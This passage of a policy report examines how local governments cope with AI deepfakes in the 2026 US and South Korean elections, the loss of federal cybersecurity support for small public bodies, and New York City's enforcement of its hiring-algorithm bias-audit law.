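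More than 70 percent of the 220 videos carried no disclosure that they used AI. The uses ranged from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness, so many of the undisclosed videos would not have deceived anyone about anything important. An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, was at the other end of that range. It showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a fabricated monologue on God and gender.

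Very little of that $187 million created work for local election offices. Talarico's campaign had the money and motive to answer the ad, and he did. A county clerk has no duty to rule on what a candidate really said, and would be unwise to try. The falsehoods an election office must answer are about voting itself. These often spread as unpaid posts, which advertising totals don't include.

Most of the claims about voting that officials had to answer in 2026 did not require AI. On Election Day, a ballot-scanning fault in Westchester County, New York, set off baseless theories that Democrats were suppressing Republican votes, according to Associated Press' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026). Earlier posts had accused touchscreen machines in several states of flipping votes from Democrats to Republicans. Officials attributed nearly all such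 complaints to user error or an easily fixed screen, according to Associated Press' *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026). In both cases something real had happened, so staff could not simply call the story fake. They had to find out what had gone wrong and explain it while running an election.

AI-made falsehoods about voting did circulate, including the masked police and a fabricated video of immigration agents at a voting site. Officials could not rebut the video completely, because the Trump administration said it had no plans to send agents to precincts en masse but did not rule out sending them in specific circumstances. Some election officials were training for that possibility, according to *PolitiFact Reports Fear Over ICE at Polls* (2026), a summary of the fact-checkers' report. An accurate correction would have had to say something like "no agents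 are at our polling places this morning", and someone would have had to keep checking that it was still true. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, reports that the FBI also warned of scammers who cloned candidates' voices and set up phony voter registration pages to steal money and data.

None of these accounts includes a local office that had to rebut an AI-made fake of its polling place or staff. Perhaps few such fakes spread. The wave of AI falsehoods many people feared in 2024 did not come either, and researchers who spoke to PolitiFact after that election partly credited new laws and AI companies' restrictions. Small offices may also have dealt with local fakes in 2026 without any reporter noticing. Nobody collects reports from all the offices, so a fake that one clerk catches may go unrecorded and surprise the next county, as can happen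 with faults in a shared AI product.

### South Korea's national monitoring team

In South Korea, a single constitutional agency, the National Election Commission, runs the country's elections and employs people to look for deepfakes.

During South Korea's 2022 presidential campaign, Yoon Suk Yeol's party used an AI avatar of him to answer voters' questions. That June, some of the party's local candidates used the avatar in fake videos in which he seemed to endorse them, and the election commission had little authority to act. In response, lawmakers at first leaned towards allowing AI content with a label. They changed course after one member, Jang Dong-hyeok, argued that the law could not easily define a fake video and that the potential for abuse was too great, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). The law they passed in December 2023 bans realistic AI-generated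 campaign material for the 90 days before an election and requires a label at other times. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won.

Staff search large online communities for posts that break the law and ask the platforms to block or delete them. They also warn or report the people behind the worst cases.

| Election | Monitoring staff | Deletion requests |
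|---|---|---|
| General, April 2024 | A new task force | 388 |
| Presidential, June 2025 | About 500, including teams in all 17 provinces and large cities | 10,510 |
| Local, June 2026 | A special team of 440 | 8,832 by May 20, two weeks before the vote |

The 2024 and 2025 request counts come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*, and the 2025 staffing figure comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election*. The Korea Herald (2024) reported that the commission had found 129 of the 2024 cases by February 16, in under three weeks. Requests rose 27-fold in a year, probably because there were more fakes and the commission searched harder for them. These counts measure the commission's activity, not the share of fakes it found or how many people had already seen them. In May 2026, an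 AI-made image that appeared to show the candidate Cho Kuk carrying his shopping through a market was viewed thousands of times before people learned it was fake.

Few cases go further than a deletion request. By May 20, 2026, the commission had issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and requested one investigation. One complaint concerned Park Seong-jin, a candidate for mayor of a district in Ulsan, who had posted a fake news report in which *TIME* magazine chose him to lead the district. The commission complained to the police on February 9, the first such complaint since the deepfake rules took effect two national elections earlier. Park withdrew from the race on February 23.

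South Korea's team of 440 is large, but giving every local office the same ability would take far more people. At South Korea's ratio of staff to population, the United States would need about 2,900 people. Divided among its 10,000 or so election jurisdictions, that would give each one less than a third of one employee's time, which is too little to learn the forensic tools properly or to notice that the same fake had appeared in many other counties.

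### Errors and objections

The commission increasingly relies on a detection program called Aegis because its staff often cannot spot good fakes by eye. In *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election*, Ahn (2026) reports 92 percent accuracy for a detection model, possibly Aegis, that the government built for the 2026 local elections.

How reliable a fake-video detector's flags are depends on which videos staff check with it. Suppose the detector is right 92 percent of the time on both real and fake videos, and staff run it on 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake. It catches 92 fakes and wrongly flags 792 real videos, so only about one flag in ten is correct. If staff first pick out suspicious videos, so that half of the 10,000 are fake, it catches 4,600 fakes and wrongly flags 400 real videos, so 92 percent of the flags are correct.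 Staff therefore need to choose what the detector checks and review what it flags, especially because a wrong flag can lead to a request to delete a citizen's political speech a week before a vote.

Even correct flags can be controversial. The law bans realistic AI campaign material even if it is harmless, and the commission often gets complaints that it is interfering with posts "simply made out of fan support". Some politicians argue that AI makes campaigning cheaper, which would help candidates with little money, and that policing every supporter's video is unrealistic. Park Myoung-ho, a political scientist at Dongguk University, expects the standards to become clearer as court rulings accumulate over several elections.

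The commission also cannot see into closed group chats, such as those on the messaging app KakaoTalk, and it has no power to delete posts itself. An American town clerk cannot see into such chats either, but she is perhaps better placed than a national team because her neighbours might show her the messages.

The June 2026 local elections then went badly for reasons unrelated to AI. Dozens of polling stations ran short of ballot papers, and within a week the police had opened a criminal investigation of the commission, according to *Election commission faces probe, major overhaul* (Jung, 2026). *No NEC Staff, No Emergency Protocols at Polling Stations* (Ha, 2026) reports that more than 190,000 people worked at the polls but none were the commission's own officials, and that its training materials did not explain what to do if ballots ran out. In October a special counsel's team found falsified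 turnout entries at 30 local election commissions, according to *Data manipulation found at 30 election commissions* (Yoon, 2026). Because the same body issues the corrections, voters who doubt its turnout figures have less reason to believe it when it calls a video fake, though none of this shows that its monitoring team did its job badly. In the United States, by contrast, a failure in Westchester County does not directly reduce trust in a clerk in Texas.

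American states could not copy the Korean ban, given what happened to California's much narrower laws. Even asking platforms to delete posts is legally uncertain. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the people suing federal officials over such requests lacked standing, so it did not decide when a request becomes censorship. A state could still offer its local offices the forensic help without asking platforms to delete anything. If each of the 108 election authorities in Illinois sent in two suspicious clips in the month before an election, a state team would have about seven a day to examine, which a few trained analysts could probably manage. Local clerks would still confirm what only they know, such as the colour of their envelopes, and the state would publish the correction.

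## The shared cybersecurity centres for local government after federal funding ended

Nobody collects reports of AI fakes from US election offices, but local governments have had a shared system for reporting cyberattacks for two decades. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments of every kind, and the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC) serves election offices. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs both, and federal money kept membership free until 2025.

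The centres deal mostly with ransomware and stolen passwords, not faulty AI products. But they are the closest American example of a shared service that detects problems for small public bodies, and AI is speeding up the attacks they track.

### What a small member received

A town joined MS-ISAC by agreeing to protect the information other members shared, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Services Guide* (2021). It then got alerts, training and access to a security operations centre, staffed day and night, that it could call for help during an attack. A free service blocked the town's computers from connecting to known harmful web addresses. Some members also had federally funded software that monitors each computer for signs of an intruder, and some had Albert, a sensor that does the same for a whole network.

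If a payroll computer in one county starts contacting an unfamiliar server, a sensor may flag the traffic, or the county's staff may phone the centre. Analysts work out what is happening and send the other members an alert naming the server, so that a town three states away can block it before the same attack arrives. In NACo's *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026), Carlos Kizzee, a senior vice president at MS-ISAC, said that staff helping one member with something "novel but trending" want to alert everyone immediately. A clerk who discovers that her town's permit chatbot gives wrong answers has no comparable way to warn other towns.

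The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also helped local bodies directly. It scanned their systems for known weaknesses at no charge. For election offices, it tested whether an outsider could break into their equipment and advised on protecting polling places. It also ran exercises on events such as an Election Day bomb threat (Karnowski and Smyth, 2025, *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections*). State officials received classified briefings on foreign threats. On Election Day, local officials could use an online "situation room" to post what they were seeing and find out whether other places were seeing it too.

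### How the support ended

The government withdrew this help in stages over about eight months.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | CISA began a review of its election work and put more than a dozen election staff on leave |
| March 2025 | The government cut $10 million from the two centres, ending its support for EI-ISAC and for ten categories of MS-ISAC's work |
| June 23, 2025 | MS-ISAC introduced membership fees |
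| September 30, 2025 | CISA's agreement with the Center for Internet Security ended, and the remaining federal money with it |
| Spring 2026 | MS-ISAC began removing members that had not paid |

The ten categories included threat analysis, help during attacks and training, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. Funding for web-address blocking and the federally funded Albert sensors continued until September. Reports differ on how much of the $10 million was cut from MS-ISAC. NACo reports that MS-ISAC lost all of it, about half of its budget, while StateScoop's *Amid cuts to federal cyber services* puts the loss at about $8.5 million. The difference was probably EI-ISAC's share. The Center for Internet Security spent roughly $1 million a month of its own money to keep services running.

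CISA lost about a third of its staff over the same period. In September 2025 it told California that it was leaving a task force that supported county election offices. Several states that voted that November reported little or no contact with the agency. In NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, says that his state had 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026.

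### The price of membership and who paid it

A local body with an annual budget under $25 million now pays up to $1,495 a year for MS-ISAC membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*. The largest bodies pay $29,995. A small body that can't afford the fee can apply for a free first year. Protecting each computer costs at least $54 a year, so a town with 20 computers would pay about $2,575 for both. An Albert sensor would add at least $11,160 a year. Election offices that want to stay in EI-ISAC have to buy MS-ISAC membership as well.

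States can buy membership for every public body within their borders, at a price that depends on population. A state with fewer than a million people pays $175,000 a year, and one with 15 to 25 million pays $850,000. New York's list price would be $850,000 for more than 20,000 eligible bodies, or about $42 each. The Center estimates $400 to $900 per body for states that size, presumably because it counts far fewer bodies. Either way, a town that joins alone pays much more.

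MS-ISAC's membership fell from 18,574 on the day its federal funding ended to 5,618 by June 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. About 2,700 of the remaining members were local bodies with their own memberships, 2,895 had joined through 15 states that pay for everyone, and the rest were states and territories. The lowest price band had 1,592 members, 254 of which paid nothing or a reduced fee. Those 1,592 members are fewer than 2 percent of the country's 91,438 local governments, most of which are probably small enough for that band. It is unclear how many small members the centre had before it introduced fees, so the share it lost may have been larger or smaller than the overall 70 percent.

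Price is only part of the reason membership is low. The Center has said that statewide memberships cover close to 28,000 eligible organisations, more than the free service ever had. But if only 2,895 had signed up by June, about nine in ten had not, although membership was free to them. MS-ISAC has cut staff, and new members now take a self-guided tour of a web portal instead of a welcome session with a person. A clerk who doesn't know her state has paid is unlikely to find the portal. EI-ISAC has the same problem. *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (Parks, 2026) reports that its membership fell below 20 percent of the former level, and EI-ISAC's director described the difficulty of telling thousands of offices that the group still existed.

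When members leave, those who stay also lose, because the centre becomes less likely to learn of an attack. Suppose an attacker tries five local governments at random, and the centre learns of the attack if at least one of them is a member. The chance that it learns is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, if 20 percent of local governments belong, and about 27 percent if 6 percent belong. Those shares are roughly what the old and new membership would be if every member were a local government.

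The loss of information has been smaller than the loss of members, because members differ in how much they contribute. In June, MS-ISAC still collected data from about 400,000 computers and other devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, both only slightly down. John Gilligan, who heads the Center for Internet Security, said that the quality of its information had not fallen. He has an interest in saying so because the Center sells memberships, but the figures support him. The bodies that left lost the most, and they were probably mostly ones that received warnings and supplied little data.

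Former members can still get some warnings free, but later than members do. MS-ISAC typically posts its advisories online within 72 hours of emailing them to members, and publishes its longer analyses about two weeks after members see them. Its free list of harmful addresses omits any that analysts are still seeing in members' current cases. The centre has also announced a free tier, MS-ISAC Connect, for meeting other officials and attending events. In Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), Kizzee says the centre would not abandon anyone, though it had not settled what help non-members would get during an attack.

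### What the states put in its place

The state responses range from a full security service to nothing. Most of the table comes from Cybersecurity Dive, NOTUS, StateScoop, Karnowski and Smyth, and testimony that state officials, including Tennessee's chief information officer (Darby, 2026), gave to a House subcommittee on May 21, 2026.

| State | What it did | Result or limit |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Runs security software and monitoring for counties and towns | Covered 102,806 devices by May 2026 |
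| Tennessee | Used federal grants to buy protection for local bodies | Covered 89,684 devices; depends on the grants continuing |
| Florida | Buys security tools for local governments with state money | Funding fell from $40 million to $15 million in one cycle |
| Minnesota | Gives election offices a team of advisers and a $3 million annual fund; hired private firms for tests and exercises | Could not replace intelligence briefings |
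| California | State agencies took over some of CISA's election planning | Orange County reported good support; Los Angeles County still used CISA but paid for some services |
| Connecticut | Found money for MS-ISAC | Was not sure it could continue |
| Washington | Left MS-ISAC because of a budget deficit | Nearly 500 local bodies lost shared information |
| Kentucky | Left MS-ISAC after reviewing its own programmes | Judged the membership poor value |

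New York, Tennessee, Florida and Minnesota had all started their programmes before the federal cuts, so the states that coped best were mainly expanding existing programmes. A small town's protection now depends a good deal on its state, which was not true when any town could join MS-ISAC for free.

New York has the strongest evidence that a state service works. Colin Ahern, the state's director of security and intelligence, testified alongside Darby that local bodies and others reported 14 ransomware attacks to the state in 2023, when its shared service began, and none in the first four months of 2026. At the 2023 rate, four months would have brought four or five attacks, and the chance of none would have been about 1 percent, so the fall is unlikely to be luck. Under-reporting is also an unlikely explanation, because New York now requires local governments to report attacks within 72 hours.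 But ransomware gangs may have moved to other targets, and Ahern gave no figures for comparable places without the service. He also compared break-ins at two counties. The county with the state's monitoring contained and fixed the problem in 37 minutes, while the county without it took about two days. The difference is plausible, but it comes from only one case with monitoring and one without.

Tennessee's result is weaker than it sounds. Darby reported that "cybersecurity maturity" rose 19.2 percent among organisations that took part for three years. The figure comes from the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a questionnaire in which organisations rate themselves from one to seven. The 208 Tennessee bodies that answered every year raised their average score for detecting attacks from 2.98 to 4.05. A score of 3 means that a body has a documented policy and 4 that it has partly documented its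 procedures, so the improvement is partly in paperwork. Bodies that kept answering were also probably the most motivated. The questions changed in 2025, which may have lowered some scores.

The government has since discontinued the review, according to Ahern. It was free and anonymous, and it let a town compare itself with similar places. Without it, finding out whether local defences get worse after the loss of federal support is harder. None of these accounts links a particular successful attack to a town's loss of MS-ISAC, and such a link would be hard to establish without a common measure.

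### The argument over the cuts

The government's main argument is that the centres duplicated CISA's own work. CISA (2025) described the end of the agreement as planned, and said that grants, free tools and its own experts would support local governments instead. *CISA ends contract with Center for Internet Security* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the agency promised every community, "large or small", direct access to help. Duplication is a reasonable worry, since a town has little use for two organisations scanning the same computers. Kentucky's decision to leave also suggests that a state with good programmes of its own may gain little from membership.

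But CISA has not shown that its direct help reached the places that lost the shared service. It told Parks that it still offered threat information and scans to election offices on request, but did not say how many it had served in Trump's second term. Paul Lux, the Republican election supervisor of Okaloosa County, Florida, had not heard of any county in the state receiving services recently. CISA has lost a third of its staff and would find it hard to give individual attention to places that a nonprofit used to reach with one email.

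Election work also faced a political objection. Trump and many Republicans in Congress argued that CISA's efforts to track false claims about elections were federal overreach and violated the First Amendment. A Homeland Security spokesperson told NOTUS that the agency's budget under President Biden had hidden "censorship, branding, and electioneering". Bridget Bean, then CISA's acting director, told staff that the agency would limit its election work to cyber and physical security. The objection could justify ending the work on false claims, but it doesn't explain cutting the threat briefings or EI-ISAC's funding, which paid for tools that protect computers.

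A stronger argument against the cuts came from Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who told the May hearing that the federal government can detect patterns across jurisdictions that no single state could. The federal government also has intelligence on foreign hackers, which Minnesota's secretary of state said his office could not buy elsewhere. Several state officials still expressed confidence in their defences, and Missouri's secretary of state said he was not worried. In a 2025 survey, 61 percent of local election officials were concerned about CISA's cuts, according to Axios' *Local election officials start looking to states after Trump cuts* (2025).

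Renewed federal funding might not restore the old arrangement, because many election officials no longer trust the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. A service that depends on members reporting their own weaknesses can't work if they fear that the information will be used against them. Matt Crane, a former Republican clerk who runs the Colorado clerks' association, discourages counties from sharing security information with the department. EI-ISAC planned its own online situation room for the 2026 midterms, without anyone from the department.

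Election offices also face a legal problem. Since 2020, 28 states have barred them from accepting private money or free help from private organisations. StateScoop reported in 2025 that the Center for Internet Security avoided these bans through its formal link with CISA. That link has now ended. An office that pays its dues is buying a service, but in some of those states a waived fee could count as a gift. The smallest offices, which most need the waiver, would have to ask a lawyer whether they could accept it.

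### Grants that each body must seek

The other main form of federal support is the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which the 2021 infrastructure law created with $1 billion over four years. The money goes to states, which must direct 80 percent of it to services for local governments, and the law reserves a quarter for rural areas. Tennessee received about $21 million over the four years, kept 5 percent for administration and spent nearly all the rest on local bodies.

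The grant programme was much larger than the information centre. The grants averaged $250 million a year, while MS-ISAC's budget before the cuts was roughly $20 million a year, or about $1,100 for each member. The two also help in different ways, since MS-ISAC can alert a town to a flaw in its firewall, while a grant can pay to replace the firewall.

A grant for individual projects, however, requires much more of a small town. Someone has to describe the project, apply, follow federal purchasing rules and report on the spending. Part of the cost usually also has to come from the town's own budget or the state's. If the town's share of a $30,000 project is 20 percent, it has to pay $6,000. If the state pays by reimbursement, the town has to pay the full $30,000 first. Florida's chief information officer, Warren Sponholtz, told the May hearing that both cost sharing and reimbursement can shut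 out small communities.

Florida's figures show how much the design of a support programme matters. The state has nearly 500 counties and municipalities, and 61 of them applied in the latest round of its federal grant, which focused on police and essential services such as water. The state's own programme, in which officials buy standard security tools and provide them to local governments, received 226 applications. The comparison is rough because the rounds covered different needs. About 90 percent of applicants to the state programme also agreed to share their security data with the state's monitoring centre. Unlike a firewall that one town buys alone, this shared data means that a threat found in one county can prompt a warning to the others.

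Free services didn't reach everyone either. At its peak, MS-ISAC had about one member for every five local governments, and some of those members were states or hospitals. It did better with counties, 78 percent of which used its services according to a survey that GovTech reported. Tennessee seems to have found the best use of a grant by turning it into a service. The state chose tools that need little work from local staff and paid for outside technicians where a town had none.

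The grant's spending rules also worked against shared services, and for a time they barred states from spending any of the money on MS-ISAC. In July 2026, SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which manages the grants, would allow purchases of single services but not memberships that bundle several. FEMA said it could not judge whether the price of a bundle was reasonable. Ahern argued that a statewide membership was among the best uses of the money. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* has since announced that states and localities can spend grant money on membership.

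Congress has extended the grant programme only for short periods. It expired in September 2025, and a November spending deal revived it until January 30, 2026. MeriTalk reported that it lapsed again the next day. A later deal extended it to September 30 (Morris, *Congress Extends Expired Cyber Laws in New Government Spending Deal*). A further stopgap funding bill extended a related law on sharing cyber threat information to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The earlier deals extended the law and the grant programme together, so the programme probably has the same deadline.

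Such extensions keep the programme's rules in force without settling its future funding. In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year (Quinlan, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*, 2026). The PILLAR Act, which would renew the programme through 2033, advanced in the House but stalled in the Senate. State technology officials were still lobbying for renewal in November (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026). A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, would restore MS-ISAC's federal funding.

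Stop-start funding is especially disruptive for the security tools that small bodies rely on, because many are subscriptions. If the money lapses, a town keeps the firewall it bought but loses the software that monitors its computers. Federal money can also come with new conditions. Four local governments sued in August 2026 after the Department of Homeland Security tied a different grant, for counterterrorism, to election security measures (Teale, 2026, *Counties and cities sue over counterterrorism grant rule changes*).

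### What AI changes

AI mainly shortens the time a small government has to react. Ahern testified that the gap between someone discovering a software flaw and an attacker being able to use it had shrunk from weeks to hours. Darby gave a similar warning about the capabilities first seen in Anthropic's Mythos models, saying that many organisations' monthly schedule for installing security updates was no longer fast enough. An advisory that reaches non-members 72 hours late might have been tolerable when attackers needed weeks, but it could now arrive after the attack.

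AI also makes fraudulent emails harder to recognise because it removes the clumsy spelling that staff once learned to look for. New York receives more reports of phishing, in which a false message tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, than of any other type of incident. A clerk who handles invoices, payroll and residents' mail is more exposed than a large city's specialist and has no colleague nearby to ask.

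The evidence that AI has already increased successful attacks on local governments is thinner. New York's response team handled 145 local incidents in 2025 and 157 in just over four months of 2026. Some of the rise comes from the new duty to report, and the state does not report how many attacks used AI. Jain listed recent attacks that shut down services in Connecticut and in Foster City, California, but did not attribute them to AI. Ransomware hit towns long before these models existed. The officials warned about speed and scale while requesting money, but the technical trend they describe is real.

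Local governments also need AI for defence, and most get it later than large companies and federal agencies. Ahern called this a "two-tiered" system and asked that state security centres receive new models at the same time as federal centres. Fourteen states, led by New York, had made a similar appeal to AI companies on May 4, 2026. In September, the Center for Internet Security started a pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026).

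A tool like that could help a shared team examine many more alerts, and a state or national centre could vet it once for everyone. It would do less for a town that used it alone. The software might find forty weaknesses in an afternoon, but the clerk would still have to get them repaired, and she may need a technician for most of them. The technicians that Tennessee provides to towns without IT staff would become more valuable as the tools improve, but the grants that pay for them have no secure funding.

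## New York City's enforcement of its hiring-algorithm law

Small local governments usually lack the staff and legal power to enforce rules on AI. New York City has more of each than almost any other local government in the United States. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has about 400 employees and can subpoena companies, fine them and take them to court. In July 2023 it began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain hiring software tested for bias. No other government had required such tests of commercial software before, so the city's record is some of the best evidence on whether a large local authority can police private companies' use of AI.

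### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in late 2021. It covers automated employment decision tools, software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or rank people, and that substantially helps or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion, such as a program that ranks résumés. DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law applies to screening at any stage, but not to software that looks for people who haven't applied. The law covers only jobs tied to an office in the city.

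DCWP published two draft rules and held two public hearings before issuing its final rule (DCWP, 2023). Under that rule, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by a person.

An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results online. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool, and list the qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess. Unless another law requires it, the employer doesn't have to offer a human review instead, so a candidate who objects to the software may have to withdraw.

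Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (2024), the most detailed early study of the law, gives a maximum of $547,500 per employer per year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. The law leaves open whether the agency could count each applicant or job posting separately, which could make the total higher.

The law imposes no duties on the companies that make hiring tools. Most employers lease their tools, so they depend on the vendors for information, and vendors often have reasons to disclose little, as city buyers have found.

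### The arithmetic of a bias audit

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool advances. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If a company's software picks 264 of 1,000 applicants for interviews, the overall selection rate is 26.4 percent.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
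|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 180 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 84 | 21% | 0.70 |

The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidance on job discrimination. A ratio below 0.80 suggests that a selection method may disadvantage a group and deserves a closer look. In the example, the tool would have had to advance 12 more women, for a total of 96, to reach 0.80.

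Local Law 144 doesn't set 0.80, or any other figure, as a pass mark. The company could publish its 0.70 and keep using the software without breaking this law. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, but DCWP doesn't enforce them and refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The auditor must also calculate ratios for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race and sex. The combinations matter because a tool can look acceptable on each measure alone. Suppose a tool advanced 30 of 100 white men, 28 of 100 white women, 28 of 100 Black men and 22 of 100 Black women. Women would have a ratio of 0.86 to men, and Black applicants would have the same ratio to white applicants, but Black women would have a ratio of only 0.73 to white men.

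The ratios are unreliable when few people apply. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the tool advances six men and four women, the ratio is 0.67. Advancing one more woman would raise it to 0.83. DCWP lets employers pool their data with others that use the same tool, which makes the figures steadier. But an employer that supplies 5 percent of the pooled data could have a very poor ratio of its own without noticeably changing the published one.

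The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. *Null Compliance* found that published audits omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. Audits under Local Law 144 also don't cover age or disability, so they would not have measured the bias at issue in the first federal settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, which concerned a program that automatically rejected older applicants.

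### Why breaches are hard to see

Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and coverage depends on how the employer uses it. Suppose two banks lease the same résumé-scoring program. One gives the score 40 percent of the weight in its decisions and gives experience and education 30 percent each, so it needs an audit because the score counts more than any other factor. The other gives the score 35 percent, experience 40 and education 25, so it doesn't need one. Applicants to both banks fill in similar forms, and only the banks' internal records show the difference.

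An employer may also misunderstand the rule or stretch it. Some human involvement does not by itself exempt a tool, which can count even if a recruiter makes the final choice. But Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, says in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* that companies can escape the law by claiming such involvement. An outsider has no way to find out how much the recruiter relied on the tool's score.

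Applicants are often unable to report a violation. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, and if the employer illegally failed to send a notice, they may not know that software was involved. DCWP still asks complainants for the tool's name and type. There is also no public list to check, because employers post audits on their own websites and don't have to file them with the city.

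For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched in autumn 2023 for the audits and notices required by the law, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, and 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted audits.

The low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because some of the 391 probably used no such software and others may have emailed their notices to applicants. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell a breach from a legitimate exemption. Their sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and they collected it only months after enforcement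 began. A volunteer-run tracker later listed about 25 companies, two of which had taken their audits down, according to Columbia News Service.

The audits that employers published were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios that the Cornell team collected were below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

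Keeping a bad audit private can be safer for an employer than publishing it. A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a published ratio of 0.70 as evidence in a discrimination case, and that case could cost the employer far more than the city's fines. The fines are also unlikely. If an employer estimated a 1 percent chance of being fined the $547,500 maximum in a given year, its expected cost would be $5,475.

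### The state audit

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a report published on December 2, 2025, the auditors concluded that the agency's system was ineffective.

The state auditors began by rechecking 32 companies whose bias audits DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the public postings, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Several of the 17 could come from one company, and no formal investigation has confirmed any of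 them. Even so, such a large gap is hard to attribute to differences of opinion.

All 32 companies had published an audit, and DCWP took their names from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review therefore covered only employers that had made some effort to comply and left out any that used a covered tool but posted nothing.

DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for its reviews and an arrangement with the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical advice. DLA Piper reports that staff neither followed the workbook nor consulted the technology office when judging possible violations.

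The auditors also tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's hotline for residents. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt.

DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in the two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The hotline's mistakes can't be the main reason for so few complaints. If real callers got through at the same rate as the auditors, two complaints would mean that about eight people had tried, which is still very few in a city with more than four million workers. It is much more likely that hardly anyone knew there was something to report.

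### The agency's reply and the year since

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because the agency had hardly looked at employers without audits. The Comptroller's findings don't prove widespread non-compliance either, since nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

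The agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to publish clearer instructions for complaints, train staff across its divisions, and track each complaint from intake to enforcement. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It would not study why so few people complain, set up ways to find violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had found, though it did not rule out reviewing some of them.

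These choices put more pressure on employers that publish audits than on those that don't. DCWP can now find faults in a posted audit and notice when it expires. An employer that posts nothing still faces little risk of enforcement unless an applicant complains.

In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office and put the agency under Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Enforcement of other laws soon became much more visible. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists actions the agency had taken by April over hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged illegal fees, but none under Local Law 144. No fine under the law appears to have been publicly reported by November 2026.

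The city's enforcement may change. In a speech around the start of October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new research and analytics division and counts algorithmic decisions among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now.

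A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP. The office would run an online complaint portal, issue warnings to the public and recommend enforcement, but could not impose fines. The portal would avoid the hotline's mistakes, but to complain, applicants would still have to know that an employer had used a tool on them.

### How much was staff and how much was design

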